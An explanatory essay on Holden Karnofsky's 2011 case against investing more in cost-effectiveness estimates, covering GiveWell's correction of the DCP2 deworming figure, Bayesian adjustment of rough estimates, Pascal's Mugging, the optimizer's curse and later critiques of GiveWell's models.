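# Karnofsky's 2011 case against investing more in cost-effectiveness estimates

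## The 2011 argument and the deworming estimate behind it

In November 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against putting much more effort into cost-effectiveness estimates, which calculate how much good a program does per dollar (for example, the cost of saving one life). Karnofsky still wanted to do as much good per dollar as possible, but he doubted that calculating it directly was the best way to do that. His main evidence was a widely cited cost figure for treating children with intestinal worms, which GiveWell had found to be too low by a factor of almost 100.

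GiveWell researches which programs save and improve lives most cheaply, publishes its research for free, and directs donations to the few programs it rates highest. It began in 2007, when two people left jobs in finance to work on the question full time, and donors have since given more than $2.6 billion to the organizations and grants it recommends. Karnofsky later co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, global health and other causes, and now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*.

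Health economists usually compare programs that prevent deaths with programs that prevent blindness by using a common unit, the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY). The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024), defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. A year lost to early death counts as one DALY, and a year lived with an illness counts as a fraction of one, called the illness's disability weight. In GiveWell's 2008 introduction to the unit, *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, Karnofsky gave the example of blindness, which has a weight of 0.6, so a condition that permanently blinds five 30-year-olds counts as about as bad as one that kills three. Researchers got the weights mostly by surveying people about how bad each condition seemed.

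Programs can also fail. The expected value of a program is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of $100 of benefit has an expected value of $10. *Economics of Mass Deworming Programs* (2017) recommends comparing expected benefit with cost, even when there is some chance of no benefit. GiveWell accepted expected value as the goal but disagreed that donors get closest to it by writing down the calculation and following the result.

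The deworming estimate came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (Jamison, Breman and colleagues, 2006), the second edition of a World Bank reference work, known as DCP2. Its 73 chapters present evidence on which health programs work and at what cost. The Gates Foundation paid for most of the project with a $3.5 million grant and gave another $4.4 million to spread the findings. Eighteen authors, many of them leading specialists, wrote the chapter on worms. They estimated that treating soil-transmitted helminths (roundworm, whipworm and hookworm) cost $3.41 per DALY averted.

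That was very cheap. In DCP2's overview of cost-effectiveness, Laxminarayan, Chow and Shahid-Salles (2006) cite a World Bank benchmark, which they call arbitrary, that counts anything below $100 per year of life saved as "highly cost-effective" for a poor country. Deworming ranked second among all the interventions in the book, behind hygiene promotion. GiveWell pointed out in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (September 2011) that, by these figures, a dollar spent on deworming bought as much health as $34 spent on family planning or more than $90 spent on treating drug-resistant tuberculosis.

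### How $3.41 became $326

GiveWell doubted the estimate long before it saw the calculations behind it. In March 2010, in *Cost-effectiveness estimates*, Karnofsky pointed out that it conflicted with a figure from the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer, who had studied a deworming trial in Kenya and put treatment for these worms alone at $280 per DALY. DCP2's own numbers also seemed inconsistent. Treating schistosomiasis, a different worm disease, supposedly cost $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY, yet treating both kinds of worm together cost $8 to $19, more than either treatment alone. DCP2 had misplaced a decimal point, and the schistosomiasis range should have been $336 to $692.

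The $3.41 figure took longer to explain, because nobody had published the calculation. Over several months GiveWell corresponded with six scholars who had some connection to it. Meanwhile it asked a volunteer, Jonah Sinick, to build an estimate of his own from the papers they recommended. Sinick (2011), in *Cost-Effectiveness in $/DALY for Deworming Interventions*, used a formula short enough to give in full. For each worm, multiply the share of children infected, the share of those whom the drug cures, and the disability weight of the infection. The sum over the three worms is the number of DALYs averted per child treated:

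- Roundworm: 0.330 × 0.95 × 0.00154
- Whipworm: 0.324 × 0.47 × 0.00135
- Hookworm: 0.418 × 0.56 × 0.00146

The total is about 0.00103 DALYs. Treatment cost 8.5 cents a child, and dividing that by the unrounded total gives $82.54 per DALY, 24 times the published figure. With an older set of disability weights, the same formula gives $11.25, though GiveWell no longer considered those weights credible.

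Then the scholars sent the original spreadsheet. Nearly all the estimated benefit came from one symptom of one infection, a lasting cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet listed 45,060 of 208,530 Latin American children aged 5 to 14, about 22%, as having this impairment. The true share was about 0.23%. GiveWell traced the gap to two misreadings of a badly labelled table in an unpublished paper.

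The table gave 4,506 cases per 100,000 children in the age group, or 45,060 per million *children*. Whoever built the spreadsheet read this as 45,060 per million *people of all ages*, of whom only 208,530 are children aged 5 to 14. Dividing by 208,530 instead of a million inflated the prevalence by a factor of 4.8. The 4,506 also counted children at risk of the impairment, and only about 5% of those at risk have it. Treating them all as impaired inflated the prevalence by another factor of 20. The correct figure from the table is 45,060 × 5% = 2,253 impaired children per million.

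The severity was wrong too. The spreadsheet gave roundworm's cognitive impairment a disability weight of 0.463, not far below that of blindness, though the source described the impairment as equivalent to losing 5 to 10 IQ points. The right weight was 0.024. In this case the person who built the spreadsheet had correctly copied 0.463 from the published tables of the Global Burden of Disease study, but someone had swapped the weights in those tables for the cognitive impairment and for the intestinal blockage that the worms can also cause.

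Together, these mistakes overstated the benefit from this one symptom by a factor of about 1,850. The total benefit changed much less, because other symptoms account for most of it once this one is corrected. Two more errors affected whipworm: another pair of weights was swapped, and the spreadsheet had a symptom lasting 0.05 years instead of twelve months. With all five errors fixed, the cost came to $326.43 per DALY. GiveWell sent a draft to the scholars who had made the estimate, and they confirmed the major errors.

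In GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*, the November post that set out the general argument, Karnofsky listed the figures GiveWell had reached along the way:

| Cost per DALY | Version of the calculation |
|---|---|
| $3.41 | DCP2 as published |
| $23.92 | Right weight for roundworm impairment, no other change |
| $256 | Right prevalence for all worms and right whipworm weights, but the wrong roundworm weight again |
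| $529 | Right prevalence and right weights for both worms |
| $385 | The same, plus a mistaken attempt by GiveWell to count long-term effects |
| $326 | All five errors fixed, short-term effects only |
| $138 | All five errors fixed, long-term effects included |
| $82.54 | Sinick's separate estimate |

Karnofsky offered the table as evidence that the estimate is extremely sensitive. One cell, the duration of a whipworm symptom, does account for the drop from $529 to $326 once GiveWell's own mistake is set aside. But most of the movement comes from errors, which are a different problem from disputable assumptions. The figures with no known error range from $82.54 to $326, a factor of four. Two choices account for most of that range: whether to count long-term effects, which the DCP2 team seems to have left out deliberately, and whether to use DCP2's treatment cost of 22.5 cents a child or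 Sinick's 8.5 cents. A factor of four is much smaller than a factor of 100, but it is enough to move deworming from one side of the World Bank's $100 line to the other.

The cost per DALY varied as much by region as by method. The $138 average combined regional figures that ranged from $77 in East Asia and the Pacific to $412 in the Middle East and North Africa, with sub-Saharan Africa at $260. It gave each region equal weight, which Karnofsky considered incorrect. A donor choosing a charity that works in one African country would learn little from even a correct average.

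### Simplified, sensitive and unchecked

Karnofsky argued against further investment because he found the best estimates then available extremely simplified, extremely sensitive to their inputs, and not reality-checked. A reality check, in his sense, is a chance for outsiders such as disease experts to notice that a figure conflicts with what they know.

Besides containing errors, the estimate was heavily simplified. The DCP2 team took its treatment costs from a single literature review and assumed the same cost per child in every region. For each infection, it took the drug's effectiveness from one paper. The calculation assumed that treatment prevented symptoms for exactly one year and that a child whose death was averted gained one year of life. It left out side effects and any benefit to untreated neighbours from reduced transmission, and it did not adjust the result for the strength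 of the evidence. In an October comment on GiveWell's September post, Karnofsky called the estimate basically a back-of-the-envelope figure that contained only a fraction of what an evaluator knows about a specific charity.

He was most alarmed by how long the figure had gone uncorrected. It appeared in 2006 and then, over the next five years, in an article in *The Lancet*, a report by a consortium of aid organizations, and the work of several charity evaluators, including GiveWell. Yet the error is easy to find once the inputs are visible. If 22% of Latin America's 110 million children aged 5 to 14 had a disability with a weight of 0.463, they would lose 11.2 million DALYs a year to this symptom alone. The official burden of roundworm from all symptoms was 31,000 DALYs in that group and 915,000 worldwide.

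Karnofsky's explanation begins with the lack of feedback. In most fields, a bad calculation eventually produces a strange result and somebody investigates. In aid, he wrote, "one can use a completely wrong figure indefinitely without ever finding out." A donor who pays for tablets may hear how many children swallowed them, but nobody reports how many DALYs the tablets averted. The only protection is a figure that outsiders can judge for themselves, and cost per DALY is hard to judge because a DALY can stand for a year of life or for many years of a minor complaint. An expert who wants to test the figure has to check the calculation behind it, which takes time and familiarity with both DALYs and the spreadsheet, and specialists in worm diseases may well lack all three.

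Colin Mathers, one of the Global Burden of Disease authors, told GiveWell that WHO already knew about the swapped roundworm weights and had corrected its own spreadsheets, but the wrong weight remained in the published tables. Giving What We Can recalls in *Neglected tropical diseases* that the DCP2 numbers had seemed roughly in line with other data, including Miguel and Kremer's paper on Kenya. That comparison was falsely reassuring because the low figure drawn from that paper, about $5 per DALY, was for treating both kinds of worm together. Even GiveWell's own page explaining the DALY equates one DALY with 41.67 years of intestinal obstruction from roundworm, which is 1 divided by the swapped weight of 0.024. The correct weight gives about two years.

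Karnofsky then described what he called a dilemma. To make its estimate less crude and less fragile, the DCP2 team would have needed to account for local infection rates, local delivery costs, reinfection, spillovers and side effects, and for the uncertainty in each. This would have made the model much more complex, and experts who had not managed to check the simple version would have found the new one harder to understand, adapt to local conditions or correct. But a simple model was too crude to use without constant outside checks, which were not happening. Since a well-funded project with eminent contributors had ended up so far from a reliable estimate, he suspected that reliable estimates might be unaffordable or impossible.

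The deworming case supports only part of this. Outsiders could not check the spreadsheet because they did not have it. Once GiveWell's staff, who were not worm specialists, had the file and the paper behind it, they found the errors. That is a strong argument for publishing the workings, which adds no complexity, and GiveWell drew that lesson in September. But the dilemma also requires that experts would leave even a *published* model unexamined if it were complicated enough. Karnofsky's reasons for expecting this are plausible, but his one worked case cannot show it. He even gave a partial counterexample in the comments under GiveWell's November post, a model of malaria transmission and bed nets that was much more complex than the deworming estimate. Its makers had picked simpler mathematics so that field biologists could follow it, and had released a spreadsheet he found readable and usable.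 He said it was an open question whether that sort of care would attract enough checking.

### A limited role for rough estimates

In November 2011, GiveWell was putting a good deal of work into cost-effectiveness estimates for its next charity rankings, and it used such estimates to rule out weak candidates early. Karnofsky proposed that it keep making back-of-the-envelope estimates, give them modest weight, and put the remaining effort into finding high-quality evidence that a program works. He had argued in August, on statistical grounds, that donors should move their beliefs only part of the way towards the result of a rough estimate. If calculation were the only way to allocate money well, he added, he would favor spending more on it until somebody got it right.

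GiveWell was only "tentatively leaning" towards investing less in cost-effectiveness estimates. Karnofsky granted that more resources, especially for data collection, would improve the estimates, but he doubted that they could improve enough to deserve a much larger role in decisions. Carl Shulman and Nick Beckstead replied in the comments that spending on estimates was tiny compared with aid budgets and that more of it could do a lot of good.

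GiveWell acknowledged that its evidence was narrow. Deworming was the only DCP2 estimate it had enough detail to reconstruct, and it did not know how many others would fail the same scrutiny. It had some reason to suspect them because, as far as it could tell, the people behind the deworming calculation had also written DCP2's cost-effectiveness chapter and worked on many of the other estimates. But getting one spreadsheet had taken so much effort that GiveWell did not plan to try to check many more estimates unless their details became public. It also warned that its corrections might contain mistakes, and its first email to the spreadsheet's author had in fact missed one of the five errors. Someone who later worked through the spreadsheets reported on GiveWell's blog that he had found another, much smaller error in DCP2.

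GiveWell thought the corrected DCP2 figures for deworming were too high, and its own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY. Part of the difference came from schistosomiasis. Sinick had calculated that treating it cost $28 to $70 per DALY, compared with DCP2's $336 to $692, mainly because more recent research supported a disability weight several times higher. By GiveWell's estimate, deworming was still a highly promising use of a donor's money, though no longer one of the two best buys in global health.

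## How far a rough estimate should change your mind

Karnofsky had made the statistical part of his case three months earlier, in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (August 2011). There he criticized a method he called explicit expected value (EEV), which means calculating how much good each option does per dollar and choosing the option with the highest result, however shaky the calculation. People who use this method often admit that their inputs are guesses, but they defend the result as unbiased, meaning it is as likely to be too low as too high.

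One of Karnofsky's examples came from the philosopher Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can. In 2010 Crouch argued for donating to Deworm the World, which spent about 74% of its money on deworming programs. He reasoned that even if the charity wasted the rest, it would avert a DALY for $3.40 ÷ 0.74 = $4.60, far more cheaply than bed nets could, so donors did not need to investigate its other work before giving. This calculation raises the cost per DALY by about a third to allow for waste, but it makes no allowance for error in DCP2's $3.40 figure, which was mistaken.

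Karnofsky thought EEV also created bad incentives. If donors ignore how well grounded an estimate is, a charity does best by announcing that it works on the program with the highest estimate and disclosing nothing that might lower that estimate.

Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants on the review site Yelp. The new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and the older one has 200 averaging 4.75. EEV favors the new one, though the old one is clearly the better bet. Yelp did not disclose its ranking method, but the beer-review site BeerAdvocate did. It effectively gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site-wide average of 3.66. By that rule, the new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97, and the old one (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210 = 4.70.

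### Averaging the estimate with the prior

Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky needed another way to decide how much weight to give an estimate. He asked Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, to write up the mathematics. Amodei's formula combines the estimate with a prior, which is what you would believe about an option's value before seeing the estimate. It also uses the estimate error, which is the likely gap between the estimate and the truth.

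Amodei treated both the prior and the error as normal distributions, or bell curves. The standard deviation of a bell curve measures its spread: about two thirds of the curve lies within one standard deviation of the mean. The variance is the standard deviation squared. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives an average in which the prior and the estimate each count in proportion to one divided by their variance:

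adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

Karnofsky used a scale on which the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average use of money scores 0, and one that beats about 84% of the alternatives scores 1. On this scale the formula shrinks to the estimate divided by (1 + error variance). An estimate of 10 comes out like this:

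| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

The errors are symmetrical in every row, so the estimates are unbiased, yet the adjusted value falls from 8 to almost nothing. The formula gives this result because ordinary programs are much more common than extraordinary ones, so a very high but rough estimate usually belongs to an ordinary program that was overestimated by chance. Crouch was therefore wrong to write in 2010 that symmetrical uncertainty gives a donor no reason to mark an option down unless the donor dislikes risk. Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, accepted the need for this adjustment in the comments on GiveWell's blog and compared it to IQ tests, where somebody who scores 150 on one test will probably score lower on the next.

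The formula assumes that nobody has already built scepticism into the estimate. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* argues against penalizing its results for uncertainty, partly because its staff already adjust most of the inputs towards what they believe.

### Pascal's Mugging

Karnofsky then considered estimates so rough that the right answer could easily be zero or twice the stated figure. He represented this by giving an estimate of X an error whose standard deviation is also X. The error variance is then X², so the adjusted value is

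X ÷ (X² + 1)

The slope of this curve is (1 − X²) ÷ (X² + 1)², which is zero at X = 1, where the adjusted value reaches its maximum of 0.5. Beyond that point, a higher estimate makes the option look worse. An estimate of 2 adjusts to 0.4, 10 to about 0.1, and a million to about a millionth.

He offered this as a solution to Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle that *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) and Nick Bostrom (2009). In the puzzle, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people unless he is given $5. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can name a number of victims so large that the expected harm outweighs the loss of $5.

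A believer in EEV might try to be conservative by assuming a 99.99% chance that the threat is empty. The expected value is then 0.0001X. If X is 1 million, that is 100 standard deviations, an overwhelming reason to pay. Karnofsky's formula instead gives a millionth of a standard deviation, and the figure keeps falling as the mugger raises the stakes. This matched his intuition that a threat to one person deserves more attention than a threat to 100.

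GiveWell had met many people who used similar reasoning to argue that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, since "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk, replied that he too rejected arguments from tiny probabilities of huge benefits. He argued for working on AI because he thought it had a large probability of a large impact.

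Other philosophers have tried to answer Pascal's mugging without relying on a prior. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, replaces the rule of maximizing expected value with stochastic dominance. This rule favors one option over another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Someone who is already very uncertain how much value the world contains will often make the same choices under either rule. But stochastic dominance never requires a bet that is attractive only because of a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff.

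### Checking from several angles

In November 2011 Karnofsky extended the model in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. Suppose that K independent estimates of the same charity all come out at X, each with an error of X. Averaging them leaves the figure at X but cuts its error to X ÷ √K, and the adjusted value becomes

KX ÷ (X² + K)

The maximum is now √K ÷ 2, at X = √K. With four independent estimates, the adjusted value peaks at 1, when each estimate is 2. That is twice the limit for a single estimate, and a charity with one estimate of 10 scores only 0.1. When X is large compared with √K, the adjusted value is roughly K ÷ X, so it doubles if the number of estimates doubles and halves if the estimates themselves double. With many independent estimates, the adjusted value is close to X, so a higher estimate does indicate a better charity.

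Karnofsky did not expect cost-effectiveness estimates to be independent, because analysts tend to use the same background data and make the same assumptions and simplifications. Two people who both copied the swapped roundworm weight from the published tables would agree with each other and both be wrong. Correlated errors limit how much commissioning more estimates can help. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of estimates removes only half of the error variance, and the adjusted value can never exceed about 0.7.

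He preferred to look for different kinds of evidence, more like an investigative journalist. In the comments on GiveWell's August post, he explained that this was why he rated bed nets above deworming. Several randomized trials and large national campaigns had found that nets reduce deaths, with fairly similar results, and deaths are easier to count than mild illness. For deworming, he knew of only one randomized study that tried to account for effects on untreated children, covering 75 schools in one part of Kenya. He could not see a sensible way to put all this into a formula. At the time, GiveWell required a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness to clear a threshold and ignored differences above it.

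### Room for smallpox eradication

Carl Shulman objected that a normal prior rules out things that have already happened. Under that prior, the chance that a charity is more than four standard deviations above the median is one in tens of thousands, and the chance that it is more than seven above is one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving charity in rich ones. Anyone who held the normal prior would have to treat the history of smallpox eradication as a mistake or a hoax. Shulman also pointed out that if humanity has a long and populous future, some work against extinction, such as tracking large asteroids, must do an enormous amount of good per dollar. The normal prior rules that out, so someone who held it could conclude, without looking at any evidence, that humanity won't have such a future.

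Karnofsky agreed that the prior on lives saved could not literally be normal and proposed a log-normal prior, in which the bell curve applies to orders of magnitude. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, about one charity in 2,000 is more than 100 times better than a charity at the 90th percentile, so such charities would be rare but possible to find. Ord thought even this prior left too little room for successes like smallpox eradication, and none for charities that do harm. The essay *on priors* later named the log-normal and the Pareto distribution, a power law with a fatter tail, as the two most reasonable candidates.

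The width of the prior matters as much as its shape. A commenter, David Barry, took a DCP2 figure for treating schistosomiasis, rounded it to $100 per life saved, and assumed that it came from the top 5% of charities. A typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and for about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Karnofsky declined to name a prior because he would first have to decide whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities. He trusted his intuition more than any prior he could write down. But where data exist on many options, researchers can estimate the prior instead of guessing it. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a method by Moon (2026) that estimates a common distribution from many policies and moves each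 policy's estimated benefit and cost towards it.

Karnofsky believed that his broad result would hold even with a power-law prior, as long as the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He said he had not proved this, but a short argument supports it. If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, a huge estimate fits every modest value about equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer one modest value to another. The adjusted value could stay high only because the true value might be huge, and that possibility contributes roughly X times the prior probability of an impact that large. When that probability falls faster than X rises, the contribution shrinks towards zero as X grows, and the adjusted value returns to the prior average.

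The assumption about error matters more here than the choice of prior. Ord doubted that the standard deviation of the error should grow as fast as the estimate, X, and suggested X ÷ 2 or √X instead. With X ÷ 2, the adjusted value still peaks and then falls, but the peak is twice as high. With √X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X + 1), which rises towards 1 and never falls. *Model Stability in Intervention Assessment*, a 2013 analysis of the model, also attributes the falling curve to the assumption that the error is about as large as the estimate. It points out that, under this assumption, new evidence could never show with high probability that a program is better than average.

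Karnofsky replied that the probability that the right answer is zero stays constant only if the error is proportional to the estimate, which he thought realistic for back-of-the-envelope figures. He said that if a calculation had put the cost of saving a life with bed nets at $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake immediately. He also thought that anyone whose adjusted value always rises with the estimate would be vulnerable to Pascal's Mugging. The √X version is a counterexample, because its adjusted value always rises but never exceeds 1.

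A log-normal prior does not stop the mugger without the same assumption about error. Suppose that the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, whatever the size of the estimate. A claim to be 100 times better than typical then adjusts to 10 times better, but a claim of 10^100 times adjusts to 10^50. The mugger fails only if his claim is just as likely to be worthless however large he makes it. This is easy to believe of a mugger, who can name a larger number without offering more evidence, but harder to believe of asteroid tracking, where the estimate is high because so many lives depend on a fairly well understood risk.

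Yudkowsky also objected to the example in which an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 adjusts to 5. The adjusted value is five standard deviations from both the prior and the estimate, so it is almost certainly wrong according to either one. Yudkowsky thought the sensible response was to admit confusion and question the inputs. Statisticians know this problem well. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, calls the compromise undesirable and attributes it to the thin tails of the normal distribution. Desgagné (2015) writes in *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* that with fatter tails, the conflict usually resolves in favor of the source with the thinnest tails.

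Whether to believe an extreme estimate therefore depends on whether extraordinary charities are more common than extraordinary mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on training AI systems with flawed measures of success, covers the case where the mistakes are more common. It proves that if errors are independent of true values and have sufficiently fatter tails, options selected for ever higher scores end up no better than average. This supports Karnofsky without his assumption that error grows with the estimate. The DCP2 error is some evidence that large mistakes are common, but it is a single case.

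### Expected value as a goal and as a method

Ord thought Karnofsky had confused the goal of maximizing expected value with the way people calculate it. Nearly everyone in the discussion, including Karnofsky, accepted the goal, and an expected value that leaves out the prior is badly calculated.

Amodei thought this objection missed that explicit calculation is often the wrong level at which to think, even when it is valid in principle. He compared it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. Promoting the rule of law in a country eventually improves many lives, but through small changes in what millions of people do and think, which nobody can add up. A rough belief that social stability is very good may come closer to the true expected value than a calculation would. He also warned that writing down probabilities makes it easy for people to forget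 the doubts they had at the time.

Jonah Sinick, who had built GiveWell's separate deworming estimate, answered that the best philanthropic projects may be many orders of magnitude better than the rest, and that intuition often misses differences that large. Another commenter, Tobi Fankhänel, cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes's finding that simple linear formulas often predict better than experts' overall judgment. Karnofsky accepted this for some cases but said such formulas have little in common with EEV, which is often complicated and full of guesses. Sinick and Amodei ended up with fairly similar views, since both wanted rough calculations to inform decisions without settling them.

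Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) raises a deeper objection, arguing that not all uncertainty can be expressed as precise probabilities. A former GiveWell analyst wrote it after about two and a half years there, mostly as the lead on its main cost-effectiveness analyses. Asked for the chance that somebody will emulate a whole human brain in a computer within his lifetime, he first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. Nothing he knows favors any of these numbers over the others, yet the choice between them could change the result of a calculation a hundredfold.

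The analyst applied the same objection to Karnofsky's intuitive prior. He argued that anyone who can draw a prior can put it into the formula. If Karnofsky could rarely make the adjustment formally, perhaps his intuitions were not priors and he should not have called the process Bayesian. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it barely weakens the advice. Amodei had said that he meant the mathematics to show that raw estimates mislead, and that using it to compute adjusted values would be much harder. The analyst agreed with many of Karnofsky's conclusions and recommended using several different models to assess an opportunity.

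### Why the formula alone does not favor spending less

Taken alone, the formula supports making estimates better. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 is worth 0.1. Reducing the error to 3 makes it worth 1, and reducing it to 1 makes it worth 5. If research could reduce errors this much at a reasonable price, donors should pay for a lot of it. GiveWell acknowledged in its November post on investment that badly flawed estimates could be a reason to spend either more on them or less.

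To conclude from the formula that less effort should go into cost-effectiveness estimates, Karnofsky had to show that their error is hard to reduce, and he used the deworming case as evidence. He conceded to Shulman that more checking would remove most mistakes of the kind GiveWell had found in the spreadsheet. But he thought error would remain from applying one general figure to a particular charity in a particular place, where his dilemma about complexity still applied. He also needed the claim from his critical-inquiry model that trials, mortality records and visits to a charity reduce error more than the same effort spent on the calculation. The deworming case cannot establish that claim, because GiveWell did not compare how much effort each kind of work would have taken or how much error it would have removed.

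## The case for better estimates, and what GiveWell learned by making them

Unlike Karnofsky, Carl Shulman saw the deworming errors as a reason to invest more in cost-effectiveness estimates. In the comments on GiveWell's November post, he pointed out that the $3.5 million grant that had paid for most of DCP2 was tiny compared with the many billions that donors spend on aid. He argued that a similar sum could pay for red teams, independent groups that search for errors in existing estimates. They could start with the top-rated programs and work down the list. He also wanted funders to grade the data behind each estimate and combine the grade with the result.

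Nick Beckstead thought Karnofsky's argument was narrower than it seemed. In his view, it was no reason to avoid making estimates in areas that had none, such as medical research, lobbying or the prevention of human extinction, because even a poor estimate can help with an initial assessment. He thought GiveWell could also still make its own estimates from better evidence and publish the calculations. If it looked at the data and then relied on intuition, outsiders would have even less to check than they had with a calculation. Beckstead also doubted that DCP2 showed that spending more on estimates would do little to improve them. Its contributors had written long chapters, and if only a small share of their effort went into the spreadsheets, a modest amount of extra money might improve the estimates a lot.

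Karnofsky agreed with Beckstead about first cuts and about GiveWell making its own estimates, and he accepted that red teams would catch most spreadsheet errors. He replied that the estimates were central enough to DCP2's purpose for its budget to count as evidence. Their one remaining disagreement was over whether more work could make estimates reliable enough to be the main basis for decisions while outsiders could still check them, which Karnofsky doubted.

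GiveWell's later history is a fair test of Karnofsky's case because it ended up relying on estimates much more than he had recommended. In its public list of mistakes, GiveWell admits that it was not highly confident in the estimates behind its 2014 recommendations. It responded by reworking its models and giving this work a higher priority. By December 2023, GiveWell called its estimates the most important, though not the only, factor in its decisions. Most of its models multiply how bad a problem is by how much of it a program prevents and how many people a dollar reaches. GiveWell expresses the result as a multiple of the good done by giving cash to poor households, and its usual bar for funding is a multiple of ten.

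### An outside check of the deworming model

In July 2022 three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to increase happiness, tried to reproduce GiveWell's deworming estimate. By then GiveWell valued deworming mainly for its possible effect on adult income, which researchers had measured in long-term follow-ups of the Kenyan trial. GiveWell's model started the income gain eight years after treatment and held it constant for 40 years. The institute noticed that the gain shrank by about 12% a year in the follow-up data. Adding this decline to the model cut the total benefit by 60%, which would have put nearly all of GiveWell's recommended deworming charities below its bar. GiveWell had known about the decline but had never published its reasons for leaving it out.

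Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, accepted part of the criticism. GiveWell's figure for the yearly gain was an average of follow-ups at 10, 15 and 20 years. If the effect declined, it must have started above that average, but the institute had started its decline from the average. The three measurements were also so imprecise that the decline might be chance. Cohen expected a correction of 10% to 30%. If GiveWell had made it in 2019, when the latest data came out, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million. The institute later agreed that a higher starting point was reasonable and that its own figure had been too dramatic.

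Cohen's other argument was more contentious. GiveWell already cut the income effect measured in Kenya by 87%, and he said this cut should shrink if the measured effect turned out to be smaller. He illustrated this with the formula for combining a prior with an estimate. With a prior of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a measured effect of 10 with an error of 1 adjusts to about 1.1, while a measured effect of 5 adjusts to about 0.8. Halving the measurement therefore lowers the final figure by only 28%.

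The institute had objected that this looked like changing one part of a model to preserve the answer. The arithmetic is sound as long as GiveWell holds its prior fixed when the data change. But the institute also asked what purpose the analysis served if prior beliefs almost entirely determined the result, and that objection is harder to dismiss. GiveWell's judgement affected the final number more than the trial did, and readers had to follow links to other documents to learn the basis for that judgement.

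Beckstead's side can claim this episode as a success. Outsiders found a questionable assumption in a published model less than three years after the data came out, whereas the DCP2 errors lasted five years in a spreadsheet nobody could see. An outsider also caught a simpler mistake. In 2018 GiveWell counted one funding gap twice and recommended $100,000 too much for Deworm the World, and the charity itself reported the error. But even the institute's researchers, who build models like GiveWell's professionally, complained that the spreadsheets were hard to follow "unless you already know what's going on." The disease experts Karnofsky had worried about would presumably find them harder still.

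### Haber and the optimizer's curse

GiveWell gave the institute $20,000 and opened a contest for more criticism. The contest drew 49 entries, from which GiveWell extracted 100 suggestions. Noah Haber, one of the two first-place winners, argued that GiveWell's rankings were vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. This is the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Coverage Critic credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with first formally describing it. Suppose ten programs are all exactly ten times as good as cash, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 14.6. Larger errors make the effect worse, so a funder who simply ranks programs by their estimates will tend to favor those with the weakest evidence.

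Haber proposed replacing each important input with a range of possible values and running a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. GiveWell would then rank programs by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th, which 80% of the results exceed.

GiveWell took a year to answer and decided against the ranking rule. It argued that its sceptical adjustments to inputs already dealt with most of the problem. The Kenyan follow-ups implied that deworming raises adult income by about 10%, but GiveWell counted only 13% of that effect, because nobody had replicated it and it seemed too large compared with the effect on schooling. GiveWell counted 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A on child deaths, and nearly all of the effect of seasonal malaria drugs, where the trials were better and had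 consistent results. Also ranking by a low percentile would penalize weak evidence twice. GiveWell also found it easier to judge whether an income gain was plausible than whether a program could be 20 times as good as cash.

GiveWell agreed to publish ranges more often, and gave mosquito nets in Uganda as an example. Its best guess was that the nets were 18 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th percentile of 27. It therefore saw a one-in-four chance that a program it estimated to be well above its funding bar was actually well below it. Staff set this range using their judgement because most of the inputs have no objective measure of error.

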